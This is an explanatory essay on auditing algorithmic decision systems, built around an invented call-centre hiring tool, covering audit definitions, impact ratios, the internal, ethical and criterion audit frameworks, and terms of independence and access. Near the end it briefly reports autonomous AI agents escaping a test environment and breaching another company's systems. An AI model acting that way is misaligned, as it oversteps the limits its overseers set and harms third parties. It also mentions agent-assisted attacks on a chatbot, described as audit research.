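# Auditing algorithmic systems in practice: what an audit needs besides technical testing

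## What an algorithm audit is and what technical testing leaves out

An algorithm audit is an independent assessment of a computer system that helps make decisions about people, such as whom an employer interviews, whom a bank lends to, or which benefit claims a city investigates. The auditor compares the system with stated expectations so that someone is held accountable for what it does. Part of the work is technical testing, which examines a model's inputs and outputs to measure properties such as accuracy, error rates and differences between groups. But the auditor also has to know how staff use the software, what the law requires, and how the process treats the people subject to its decisions.

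In an invented example, a vendor builds hiring software that scores each job application from 0 to 100, using written answers and a short recorded video. A retailer buys it to fill jobs in its call centre, which makes the retailer the deployer. Its recruiters look at the scores when choosing whom to interview. The applicants are the affected people, and many may not know that the software exists.

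*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target", carried out "via an evaluation of articulated expectations" with "the implicit or explicit objective of accountability".

Independence here requires only that the auditor be operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, so the auditor may work for the same company. A separate compliance team at the vendor could therefore audit the hiring tool, but the engineers who trained the scoring model could not, however carefully they tested it.

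An audit needs a specific target, and "hiring algorithms" in general is too broad. The target might be the scoring model, the product with its settings and manual, or the retailer's whole hiring process, including the recruiters. When a company keeps its product closed, Birhane and colleagues accept a substitute. For example, one audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio examined OpenCV, its underlying open-source software. The choice of target matters because finding no problems in the scoring model gives no assurance about the recruiters.

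Expectations can range from general principles to numerical thresholds. A principle such as "the tool should be fair" gives an auditor very little to check. An audit criterion is a requirement that evidence can show to be met or not met, for example that the retailer records every case in which a recruiter overrides a score.

Finally, accountability means that the findings feed into a judgement with consequences. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, adopt the same definition and stress that an audit does not end with the performance analysis, because the audited organisation must face consequences or otherwise act on the outcome. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to the accountability they aimed at. They divide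 a typical audit into four stages: discovering possible harms, identifying standards, analysing performance and communicating the results. Almost all technical testing happens in the performance analysis.

### Three neighbours of the audit

In a model evaluation of the hiring tool, the vendor's engineers might set aside some past applications, run the model on them, and report how often its scores agree with the decisions recruiters made at the time. The same measurements can serve as evidence in an audit if someone outside the engineering team uses them to judge a named system against a stated requirement. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) complain in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that people now use the word "audit" more loosely, for almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

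An impact assessment looks at what a system could do to people. Before buying the tool, the retailer might work out which applicants it could harm and how to reduce that harm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) separates such assessments from audits because proposals for impact assessments typically concern internal work, and because an effective external audit needs a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

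A certification is a formal statement that a tool or its vendor meets a standard. An audit can supply the evidence for it, but any gaps in the audit then carry over to the certificate. In forensic science, compliance with a standard works much like a certificate. Jin and colleagues read five audit reports on software that US laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. All five could pass as compliant with the relevant standard, but all fell short of its goals. They mostly measured narrow software performance, whereas the standard was meant to ensure testing of the wider system of people and equipment. Laboratories still cite compliance to persuade judges that the software's results are reliable. This is known as audit washing, in which a weak audit lends credibility to an inadequate system.

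Sources also disagree about the access an audit requires. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed in *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), describes an audit as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes audits that require formal access. Taken strictly, the two accounts are incompatible. Birhane and colleagues' definition covers both, which is a good reason to prefer it. The history of the practice explains how one word came to be used for two such different activities.

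### From housing tests to legal duties

In the 1940s, activists in the United States began visiting housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally, as Head and Metaxa recount in *AI Auditing*. No civil-rights statute yet protected the people the activists were acting for. According to Vecchione and colleagues, the civic groups and researchers behind such studies had to rely on persuasion, using information about how common discrimination was. Some groups met the businesses afterwards to discuss the findings.

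Anti-discrimination laws followed in the 1960s, and the tests were then used to enforce them. In the 1970s the US housing department sponsored large nationwide studies. In a paired test, two people matched on everything except race ask about the same home, and the researchers compare how each is treated. Later researchers sent résumés instead of people. In one well-known study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four résumés to each of more than 1,300 employers' newspaper job advertisements, varying the signals of race, and found that employers called Black applicants back far less often. Résumé studies gave researchers more control and larger samples, but Vecchione and colleagues argue that they also cut the work off from the communities it was meant to serve.

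The method then moved online. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard looked up 2,184 racially associated names and recorded the ads that Google's ad service placed beside the results. Ads suggesting an arrest record appeared far more often with Black-sounding names. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) points out that the test could not show why. Someone might have targeted the names deliberately, or users' searches and clicks might have produced the pattern.

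Legal duties to audit came last, though financial audits offered a long precedent. New York City passed a law on hiring tools in 2021. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, commission a "skilled person's report". *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) treats the EU and UK provisions as the foundation of a new auditing industry. Unlike the housing testers, professionals in this industry work under contract and have some access.

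### Who audits, and what they can see

In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey and interview study of the field, says that first-party auditors have high access and are well placed to get problems fixed, at least in theory. The public seldom learns what they found. In one exception, Amazon made headlines in 2018 for dropping a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. With the invented tool, access also depends on which organisation does the audit. The vendor's team can read the code and the training data but may never have watched a recruiter at work, and the retailer's team is likely to have the opposite problem.

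In a second-party audit, the organisation hires the auditor, and their contract determines what the auditor can see. This access can vary widely, as two audits of candidate-screening companies show. Contractors for pymetrics examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA, working for HireVue, assessed documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue then made the final report available only under a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results.

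Third-party auditors have no contract with the organisation. They can publish what they like, but usually have to work from outputs, public records or data that users volunteer. The news organisation ProPublica worked this way when it analysed a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It showed that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Birhane and colleagues add that such auditors struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the companies they study. An outsider could send fictitious applications to the retailer, but would see only the invitations and rejections, not the scores.

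Labels for auditors are used inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people call a hired consultant a "third party". When pymetrics marketed its audit under that name, researchers objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) sorts auditors by contract, which at least lets readers see who had commercial ties to whom.

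### The impact ratio

The most familiar number in a hiring audit needs no access to code at all, only four counts. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to the call centre, and the tool's scores put 30 of the women and 50 of the men through to the next round. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

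- Selection rate for women: 30 / 100 = 0.30
- Selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- Impact ratio for women: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The ratio here is 0.60, and 40 women would have had to advance for it to reach 0.8. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces job-discrimination law, adopted for employers. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, but a large gap may mean little when the numbers are small, and a small gap may matter if it is statistically and practically significant. EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), which applied the guidelines to hiring software, called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

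### What the ratio cannot answer

The impact ratio does not show whether the tool predicts the right thing. If the retailer drew names from a hat, the ratio would average out close to 1, but the draw would not identify who can handle an angry customer. Accuracy figures do not necessarily help either. If the vendor trained the model on recruiters' past decisions, high accuracy means that the model imitates those recruiters, whether or not they chose well. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines call for evidence of validity, such as data showing that a procedure predicts important elements of job performance. The evidence must also fit the way the employer uses the score, because evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking every applicant. To judge any of this, an auditor has to find out what the job consists of and how the retailer knows that someone does it well.

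Technical testing also leaves out what staff do with the score. Suppose the vendor adjusts the tool so that 45 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men advance. The ratio rises to 0.90, well above the threshold. Recruiters then invite 18 of the 45 women and 30 of the 50 men. Over the whole process, the selection rates are 0.18 and 0.30, so the ratio is back at 0.60. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the review found substantial further discrimination after the first callback. They also cite research showing that judges follow risk scores inconsistently.

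A system's results also depend on its settings. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress, using the default 80% confidence threshold, the product wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the threshold should have been 99%. The two sides disagreed about which use of the software the test should represent. To learn how the retailer's recruiters use the hiring tool in practice, an auditor will have to watch them work and read the tool's settings and override records.

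An auditor also cannot tell from the ratio which legal test applies. In US law, a neutral practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. *Select Issues* divides a typical case into three questions: whether the practice has such an effect, whether it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The ratio helps answer only the first. The employer may also be liable for a tool that a vendor designed, even if the vendor's assurances about it were wrong. The nearest concept in the EU is indirect discrimination, and an auditor cannot assume that a US rule of thumb determines whether it has occurred.

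The legal position is changing even in the United States. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC in June that its guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. National Law Review reported that the federal agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, effective in January 2027, that would rescind the EEOC's interpretive parts of the guidelines without changing how other agencies apply them. Yet Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that disparate-impact liability will outlast the guidelines. These developments don't change how the ratio is calculated, but the legal consequences of a result of 0.60 are a question for a lawyer.

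Rejected applicants appear in the calculation only as the 70 women and 50 men who did not advance. These counts do not show whether the applicants knew that software had scored them, whether the video step worked on their phones, or whether anyone would correct a mistake. The calculation also leaves out people who started an application but did not finish it. Suppose 150 women began and 50 gave up at the video step, while all 100 men who began finished. Measured from the start, the women's selection rate is 30 / 150, or 0.20, and the ratio drops to 0.40. The 1978 guidelines cover a version of this problem, since a smaller gap can count as adverse impact where the employer's own actions have discouraged a group from applying. An auditor working only from the vendor's file of completed applications would not see that these women had given up, so someone has to ask the people who left what happened.

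### What "grounded" means

A grounded approach to auditing starts from where organisations use these systems and what auditors do there. Principles such as fairness and transparency still matter, but an auditor could not work out from them alone to look for abandoned applications or a default threshold. Vecchione and colleagues describe the aim as assessing bias in "actual, not optimal" conditions of use. One audit that Birhane and colleagues describe did this for child welfare algorithms through workshops with front-line workers and affected families.

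Auditors' own practice also provides evidence, though not much so far. *Who Audits the Auditors?* identified 438 people and 189 organisations in or near the field, interviewed ten leading figures, and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 of the respondents had ever taken part in an audit.

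## Audit frameworks and how auditors actually work

An auditor examining the call-centre hiring tool has to decide what to look at first, which documents to request and what the audit should produce. Researchers have published general procedures, called frameworks, for doing this. Three of them cover most of the range of approaches. The internal audit is designed for a company's own staff to carry out, the ethical audit starts from the interests of affected people, and the criterion audit uses methods from financial auditing.

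### The internal audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out a procedure that a company's own audit team can follow before a product launches. It draws on finance and medical devices, where companies already keep records that others can check. The procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces its own documents, called artifacts. The paper illustrates the procedure with an imagined consultancy that has two clients, one who wants a smile detector to trigger the cameras in its photo booths and one who wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

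During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles the company has committed to. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers the harms the product could do and how severe they would be. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to join the review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

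Mapping means working out who built what, mostly by interviewing the engineers and product staff. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the photo booth, the list includes customers whose smiles the detector misses because they are autistic or come from a culture with different conventions about smiling. With the screening tool, a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Someone has to choose which error to tolerate more of. Raji and colleagues treat this choice as a question of values, so the interviewers should find out who made it and why.

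Next, the auditors collect the project's documents and compare them with a checklist. Two types of document are now fairly standard: model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and datasheets, which describe a dataset and how it was collected. The photo booth's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. If a document is missing, the auditors may write it themselves or make the product team write it.

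Most of the technical testing comes in the fourth stage. The auditors feed the system inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list, then rate each risk as high, medium or low according to its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. The photo booth project might go ahead after the system is retrained on more varied faces, with the automatic trigger switched off by default. The consultancy might cancel the child-abuse tool. A summary report draws on a file of all the documents, which later readers can use to reconstruct the main decisions.

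Both commissions are invented, so they illustrate the procedure without testing it. Raji and colleagues do not cover how a company should choose which systems to audit. They expect engineers to ask how close two groups' results must be before a model is acceptable, but they do not answer the question. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with their employer, which can turn an audit into reputation management.

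### The ethical audit

*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) defines an ethical audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on people's rights and interests, and of the features or situations that cause that impact. The auditor begins by asking what the audit is for. A regulator may want to know whether a system breaks a rule, a buyer may want to limit its risks, and a member of the public may want to decide whether to deal with the company.

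The auditor then examines the context, which Brown and colleagues think earlier proposals neglected. This includes who deploys the algorithm, what they believe it does, how they use its output, and whether the training data represents the people it evaluates. Brown and colleagues give the example of a loan-risk tool, where a loan officer's use of the score may cause more harm than biased training data. The same software can therefore do well in an audit of one deployment and badly in an audit of another.

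The auditor uses this context to list the interests at stake, and splits broad groups whose members face different threats. "Applicants", for example, is too broad a category if the video step is much harder for some of them. Separately, the auditor scores the algorithm on 13 metrics in five categories: bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access. Many of these metrics are not calculations. Transparency of use, for example, is about whether people know the algorithm is being used.

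A relevancy matrix connects the interests to the metrics. For each pair, the auditor asks how much poor performance on the metric would threaten the interest. In Brown and colleagues' example of a fictitious essay-grading algorithm, bias has low relevance to students' privacy, but transparency of data collection has high relevance. For students' interest in non-discrimination, bias has high relevance. Transparency of data collection has medium relevance, since the vendor might use the essays to update the algorithm and so compound any bias.

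Each result is a pair, a metric score and a relevance. The auditor looks for low scores with high relevance. With invented scores, part of the result for the hiring tool might look like this:

| Applicants' interest | Metric | Score | Relevance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equal chance of an interview | Societal bias | Low | High | Flag |
| An equal chance of an interview | Transparency of architecture | Low | Low | No flag |
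| Being able to contest a mistake | Transparency of use | Low | High | Flag |
| Privacy of the recorded video | Data security | High | High | No flag |

A low score always means poor performance, so a low score for bias means that the tool is biased. Keeping the score separate from the relevance lets different people work on each. It also lets an auditor who encounters the same software at another employer reuse the scores that do not depend on the setting.

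The framework's weak point is its scoring. Brown and colleagues say that every metric needs a standard rubric but do not supply one, so two careful auditors could easily disagree about what counts as low. They present the framework as a sketch. In *Algorithm Auditing Framework*, a post that accompanied the article, Brown (2021) wrote that the three had been trying it out for three years and called their thoughts "very incomplete".

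### The criterion audit

The same three people later helped write a much stricter procedure. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Lam, Lange and colleagues, proposes an external audit that determines whether a system complies with a law or other standard. All six authors work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, and they acknowledge that wide adoption would be good for business.

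Lam and colleagues model their approach on the financial audit, in which a company prepares its accounts and an outsider gives an opinion on them. The company tests its own system, and the auditor checks the quality and truth of what the company submits. This is cheaper when the company already has an internal audit team. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them. The danger is that auditors will approve the company's work without properly checking it, and Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may guard against this better.

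The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and what surrounds it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor forms a first opinion and can ask for more documents or interviews.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that states whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may first correct factual errors.
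5. The system receives a certificate that records the outcome.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools. Eight concern analyzing disparate impact. The company must define the tool, describe the dataset, say what counts as a positive outcome and disclose the impact ratios. One of the more detailed sub-criteria requires the company to justify its choice of positive outcome, so that the auditor can judge whether interviews or job offers are the better basis for the selection rate.

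The other six criteria cover governance and risk assessment, which the law did not require. Lam and colleagues added them because they doubt that anyone can trust the ratios without knowing how the company produced them. The company must name someone accountable for the risk of disparate impact, and that person must have enough influence to change the product. The company must also have identified and evaluated the risks of bias. If it found in its risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor responsible for the statistics should ask whether the ratios take page position into account.

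### The three compared

| | Internal audit | Ethical audit | Criterion audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | The company's own audit team | Left open | An independent outside auditor |
| Against what | Principles the company has declared | The rights and interests of the people affected | Published criteria drawn from a law or standard |
| With what evidence | Development documents, staff interviews, tests designed to provoke failures | Facts about the context, tests, written assessments of 13 metrics | The company's own documents and test results, which the auditor verifies |
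| Ending in | A report and a repair plan, or a decision not to launch | A list of interests that poor performance threatens | A public opinion, an outcome such as pass or fail, and a certificate |

An organisation could use more than one of these. Lam and colleagues expect internal auditors to produce documents that an external auditor later verifies, so the internal audit and the criterion audit are fairly compatible. The ethical audit and the criterion audit are harder to reconcile, because they differ in whether the auditor should know in advance what to look for.

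### Narrow criteria or broad inquiry

Two auditors who apply the same criteria to the same evidence should reach roughly the same result, and someone choosing between two hiring tools can compare the tools' audit reports line by line. Lam and colleagues add that a fixed procedure lets auditors get through more work, which matters when an organisation may use dozens or hundreds of algorithms. It also protects auditors. One who certifies that a tool is "fair" could be liable for anything that later goes wrong, but an opinion that 14 written conditions hold is much easier to defend.

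A system can satisfy audit criteria and still do harm. The New York criteria require the company to disclose women's impact ratio, but it can meet that requirement whether the ratio is 0.60 or 0.95. The company could also meet the criterion on datasets by accurately describing its file of completed applications, without mentioning the women who gave up at the video step. Lam and colleagues accept much of this. They write that overly restrictive legal requirements can reduce an audit to a "checklisting exercise", and they think New York's rules point auditors in the wrong direction because the rules specify how to disclose ratios but do not require anyone to reduce bias.

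They answer that the law is at fault, and that better rules would produce better criteria. They can also point to the criteria on risk assessment, under which an auditor could reject an assessment that overlooked the video step, so the narrow audit can cover unexpected harms. But to reject the assessment, the auditor must already know or suspect that the video step matters, and that knowledge comes from the kind of open inquiry that the ethical audit starts with.

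One argument for narrow audits is that a company can agree with a broad, vague report and change nothing. Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits have more impact when they name a specific target and make specific demands. They cite ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which critics found too high-level to support any particular allegation or remedy.

An auditor can search widely and still report precise findings. Birhane and colleagues recommend roughly that combination, warning that too narrow a scope can hide systemic causes. An auditor would need a broad search to make a finding as specific as "The video step loses a third of the women who start an application."

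Practitioners also disagree about how closely regulation should define an audit. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the 2022 field survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define explicitly what an audit involves, and 53% wanted only standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, then chief executive of the audit firm Parity, worried that a legal requirement for "audits" would attract disingenuous businesses. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA worried that the law would set a definition and that "it'll be too narrow".

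Both fears are reasonable, and a definition alone does not remove O'Sullivan's. Lam and colleagues report that little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass, or companies from seeking out a lenient one. Published criteria at least let outsiders see how lenient an audit was. A broad audit that relies on private judgement would probably be easier to soften without anyone noticing.

Some recent proposals combine standardization with discretion for auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers companies that build the most advanced models, recommends a standard process in which auditors may choose their methods, set criteria and change the scope when new issues emerge. This makes audits less comparable, since two auditors could apply different criteria to similar companies.

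Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, combine a rubric of good practice at each stage of a system's life with interview questions for everyone from the organisation's leaders to the communities affected. They call this "assurance" and keep "audit" for checks on outcomes after deployment, although their procedure would count as an audit under the broader definition. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing-assistance tool at a government agency, and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but the research team ran both trials itself, so the trials provide little evidence of how well outsiders could use the same materials.

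For the hiring tool, it makes sense to inquire broadly first and then write criteria for the conclusions the auditor is willing to sign. Findings that fit no criterion can go into the report separately, without a formal opinion. This costs more than a narrow audit, and someone has to agree to pay for the broad inquiry.

### What auditors examine

The best evidence on auditors' working habits describes the years from 2018 to 2023, when few legal duties to audit were in force. In the 2022 survey, 46 auditors reported which parts of a system they assess. Of these, 78% checked accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, and the same share checked the quality of the training data. Real-world outcomes came next, at 74%, followed by compliance with legal requirements, at 65%. Only 52% looked at the company's environment and engineering process, and only 52% looked at whether people could report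 harm or appeal a decision.

The four most common methods were all quantitative, and more than 70% of auditors used each of them. Fewer than 40% examined protection for whistleblowers or trained the company's staff to recognise bias. Yet most respondents, including people who had never done an audit, thought a good audit also needed qualitative work. These answers are self-reports, and the sample was mostly American and European.

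Respondents also considered the statement that bias audits should focus on disparate outcomes and that the code and methodology are not important. Overall, 74% disagreed, but only 33% of first-party auditors and 38% of third-party auditors did. Third-party auditors have a practical reason to think they can manage without the code, but that reason doesn't apply to first-party auditors. Each of the two groups contained at most a dozen people, so a few different answers would have changed these percentages substantially.

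Academic audits also focus mainly on the technology. Birhane and colleagues sorted their 341 papers, some of which discuss auditing as a practice, by what each one examined. Most of the audits tested a product, model or algorithm. Only 15 of the abstracts they analysed described what they call ecosystem audits, which study the people and institutions around a system. Six of those 15 mentioned interviews, workshops or other qualitative methods. The word "accountability" appeared in a third of the ecosystem abstracts, 14% of those on products, models and algorithms, and 9% of those on datasets. Counting words in abstracts is a crude measure of an audit's purpose, and the papers came from computing conferences, so the sample leaves out most work by sociologists and economists.

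### The tools they have

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, looked at the tools available for audits. Between August 2022 and September 2023 they collected 390 of them, counting checklists and statements of principle as well as software. They also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, newsrooms, universities and government agencies. They then sorted the tools by the stage of an audit that each one supports:

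| Stage | Tools | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | Databases mostly record harm after it has happened; few tools help auditors work with affected people |
| Setting standards | 184 | 75 are statements of principle; auditors found many tools too vague or too focused on fairness |
| Access provided by the operator | 12 | The operator controls what auditors see |
| Independent data collection | 42 | Software for collecting web data keeps breaking |
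| Analysing performance | 116 | Auditors doubted some methods; only two tools support qualitative analysis |
| Communicating results | 2 | Both only visualise datasets |
| Advocating for change | 13 | Auditors wanted more places to meet and share work |

The numbers add up to more than 390, so some tools must appear under more than one stage. Even so, far more tools cover standards and performance analysis (300 entries combined) than discovering harms, communicating results and advocating for change (58 combined).

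Auditors did not always feel well served, even where they had many tools. Despite 184 entries under standards, one civil-society auditor asked, "What are we auditing for?" Only 8% of those tools included any code or data. In performance analysis, the most popular tool on the software site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Ojewale and colleagues cite work arguing that the underlying method is easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure was just. An auditor at a start-up doubted that some monitoring and validation methods were valid at all.

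Auditors did much of their work on tasks that no existing tool supported. One government auditor put 90% of the effort into finding out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, whether it made sense to join them, and which measures to draw from them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed for managing or cleaning data in an audit. Journalists often built their own software to collect data from websites, then had to keep repairing it. One journalist still preferred this to access on a company's terms, because what can be seen from inside can be very limited and the outputs are what affect people.

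The number of tools is an imperfect measure of the need for them, because auditors can do some of their work without specialized tools. For example, they can discover a harm by phoning rejected applicants and report a finding in a letter. The interviews are therefore better evidence of need than the tool counts, although the researchers recruited largely through their own networks and all the interviewees worked in North America or Europe.

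### What happens after an audit

In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make. The figure counts auditors, so it does not show what share of their recommendations were not adopted. Auditors ranked organisations' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as the top two barriers to their work. Several interviewees said that company lawyers preferred not to know, because a firm that investigates its own model may find discrimination and then have to deal with it. Of all respondents, 89% agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure.

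Birhane and colleagues compared different kinds of auditor and judged that journalists' audits had the most impact, which included ending the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Legal action also worked. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, helped to reverse the algorithmic grading of A-levels, the English school-leaving exams, and the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts in Idaho. The effects of academic papers and consultancies' audits were often unclear.

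The comparison is somewhat biased in the journalists' favor, because Birhane and colleagues searched for academic papers systematically but, for journalism, chose two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, whose successes are well known. Consultancies' results are often confidential, so some of their effects may not be publicly known. Still, the comparison suggests that an auditor can have influence without inside access, as long as someone with power over the system acts on the findings.

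### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

New York's law, which took effect in 2023, and the EU's audit duties for large platforms are both newer than the survey, so standard procedures may well be more common now. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits of whole AI systems and reports more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and most had no external, independent auditor. On this evidence, researchers have kept proposing new frameworks, and no standard one has emerged. However, the review covers published research, and commercial auditors may never publish their work.

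*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) likewise describes existing frameworks as misaligned in scope, metrics and method, and existing tools as inadequate. It cites a 2023 study for the first claim and Ojewale and colleagues for the second, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Interviewing auditors may also have become harder. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), an analysis of published audit reports on EU platforms, notes that confidentiality agreements may rule out interviews with the auditors who wrote the reports.

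In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, which is newer than the surveys, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave 71 people AI agents to help them probe a shopping chatbot. The share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but people often accepted the agents' judgements and draft reports with little change.

### Gaps between framework and practice

The studies document these gaps, most of them with figures from the 2022 survey:

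- A criterion audit depends on standard, published criteria. Only 7% of auditors said that they used a standardised framework and set of tools, and most had built their own.
- An internal audit depends on thorough documentation. Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees reported that companies often left out how they had sampled the data, where it came from, which version of the model they were describing or why they had designed it that way.
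- An ethical audit starts from the interests of affected people. Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, and two supplied documents showing that they had involved them.
- Raji and colleagues want auditors to consider known problems with systems already in use. Yet 18 of 43 auditors lacked the access they needed to reports of harm after deployment, and 35% of those who answered a separate question either did not know about such reporting or did not include it in their audits.
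- An internal audit ends in a repair plan. For 28 of 43 auditors, the audited organisation would not commit itself to fixing problems within a set time.
- A criterion audit ends in a public report. When the survey asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, seven supplied documentation of any kind and four linked to results, although 82% agreed in principle with publishing at least something. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients.
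- Lam and colleagues want trained, accredited auditors and certified systems, but they admit that auditors still learn mostly on the job. Survey respondents ranked accreditation and certification among the least important of 13 possible reforms.

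## Agreeing independence, funding and access

Suppose the retailer asks a consultancy to audit its hiring process for the call centre. The retailer cannot hand over the vendor's code or training data, and its sales contract with the vendor may not mention audits. The consultancy therefore has to agree terms with both companies before it starts. Any terms it doesn't secure then will be harder to get later, when one of the companies may have seen a finding it dislikes.

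### Independence and funding

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, and the second is review by another team in the same reporting line. The third is review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, which is how most outside audits of algorithms work today. The highest grade goes to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and can enforce a right of access.

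Payment by the company is the easiest to arrange, and it puts the cost on the organisation that benefits from the system. It also lets the company choose a lenient auditor and drop a strict one. A regulator or a foundation has less interest in a favourable result, but their money is limited, particularly in the Global South, and it doesn't guarantee that the company will cooperate. Outside funding may not remove every tie to the company. METR, a non-profit that assesses the most advanced AI models, relies on donations, but the companies it assesses have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

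When the company pays for the audit, safeguards can limit the damage to the auditor's independence. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the company, or if it takes a fee under strict rules against conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company, that staff wait before moving between the auditor and the company, and that the auditor sell the company few other services. The EU's Digital Services Act bans fees that depend on the audit's result. The consultancy should worry if the vendor provides a large part of its income, or if a colleague is advising the vendor on how to pass the audit.

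An auditor can also be too similar to what it audits. If the vendor and the consultancy use the same language model to check the vendor's tool for faults, the two checks will tend to miss the same ones. As an illustration, assume each check misses 10% of faults. If the misses are unrelated, both checks miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1% of faults. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90), or 5.5%. The second check then adds much less than it appears to, however the consultancy is paid.

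### Who sets the scope

A company that sets the scope of an audit knows the system and can predict what the audit will cost, but it can also leave out subjects it would rather not discuss. An auditor who sets the scope can pursue whatever the evidence suggests, though few companies will sign a contract with no limit on time or subject. A regulator or a published standard can also set the scope, which makes audits narrower but easier to compare. A reasonable compromise is an agreed minimum that the auditor may extend, with a budget for doing so.

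An investigation of OpenAI in 2026 had much tighter terms. The company's autonomous agents had escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Investigators working on such terms may still answer the agreed questions well, but they can do little about new questions that arise during the work.

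For the hiring tool, an audit scope that covers the scoring model but omits the video step would be a bad sign, especially if the retailer already knew that women were dropping out at that step.

### Who owns the findings

Consultants' clients often expect to own the report they paid for. A company that owns the report may be more candid because it controls who reads it, but it can also withhold the report. If the auditor owns the findings, it can publish them and respond to anyone who misquotes them, though the company may share less. They can also divide ownership, with the company keeping its confidential material and the auditor keeping its conclusions and working papers. The arrangement has failed if the company cites the audit in its marketing but outsiders cannot read it.

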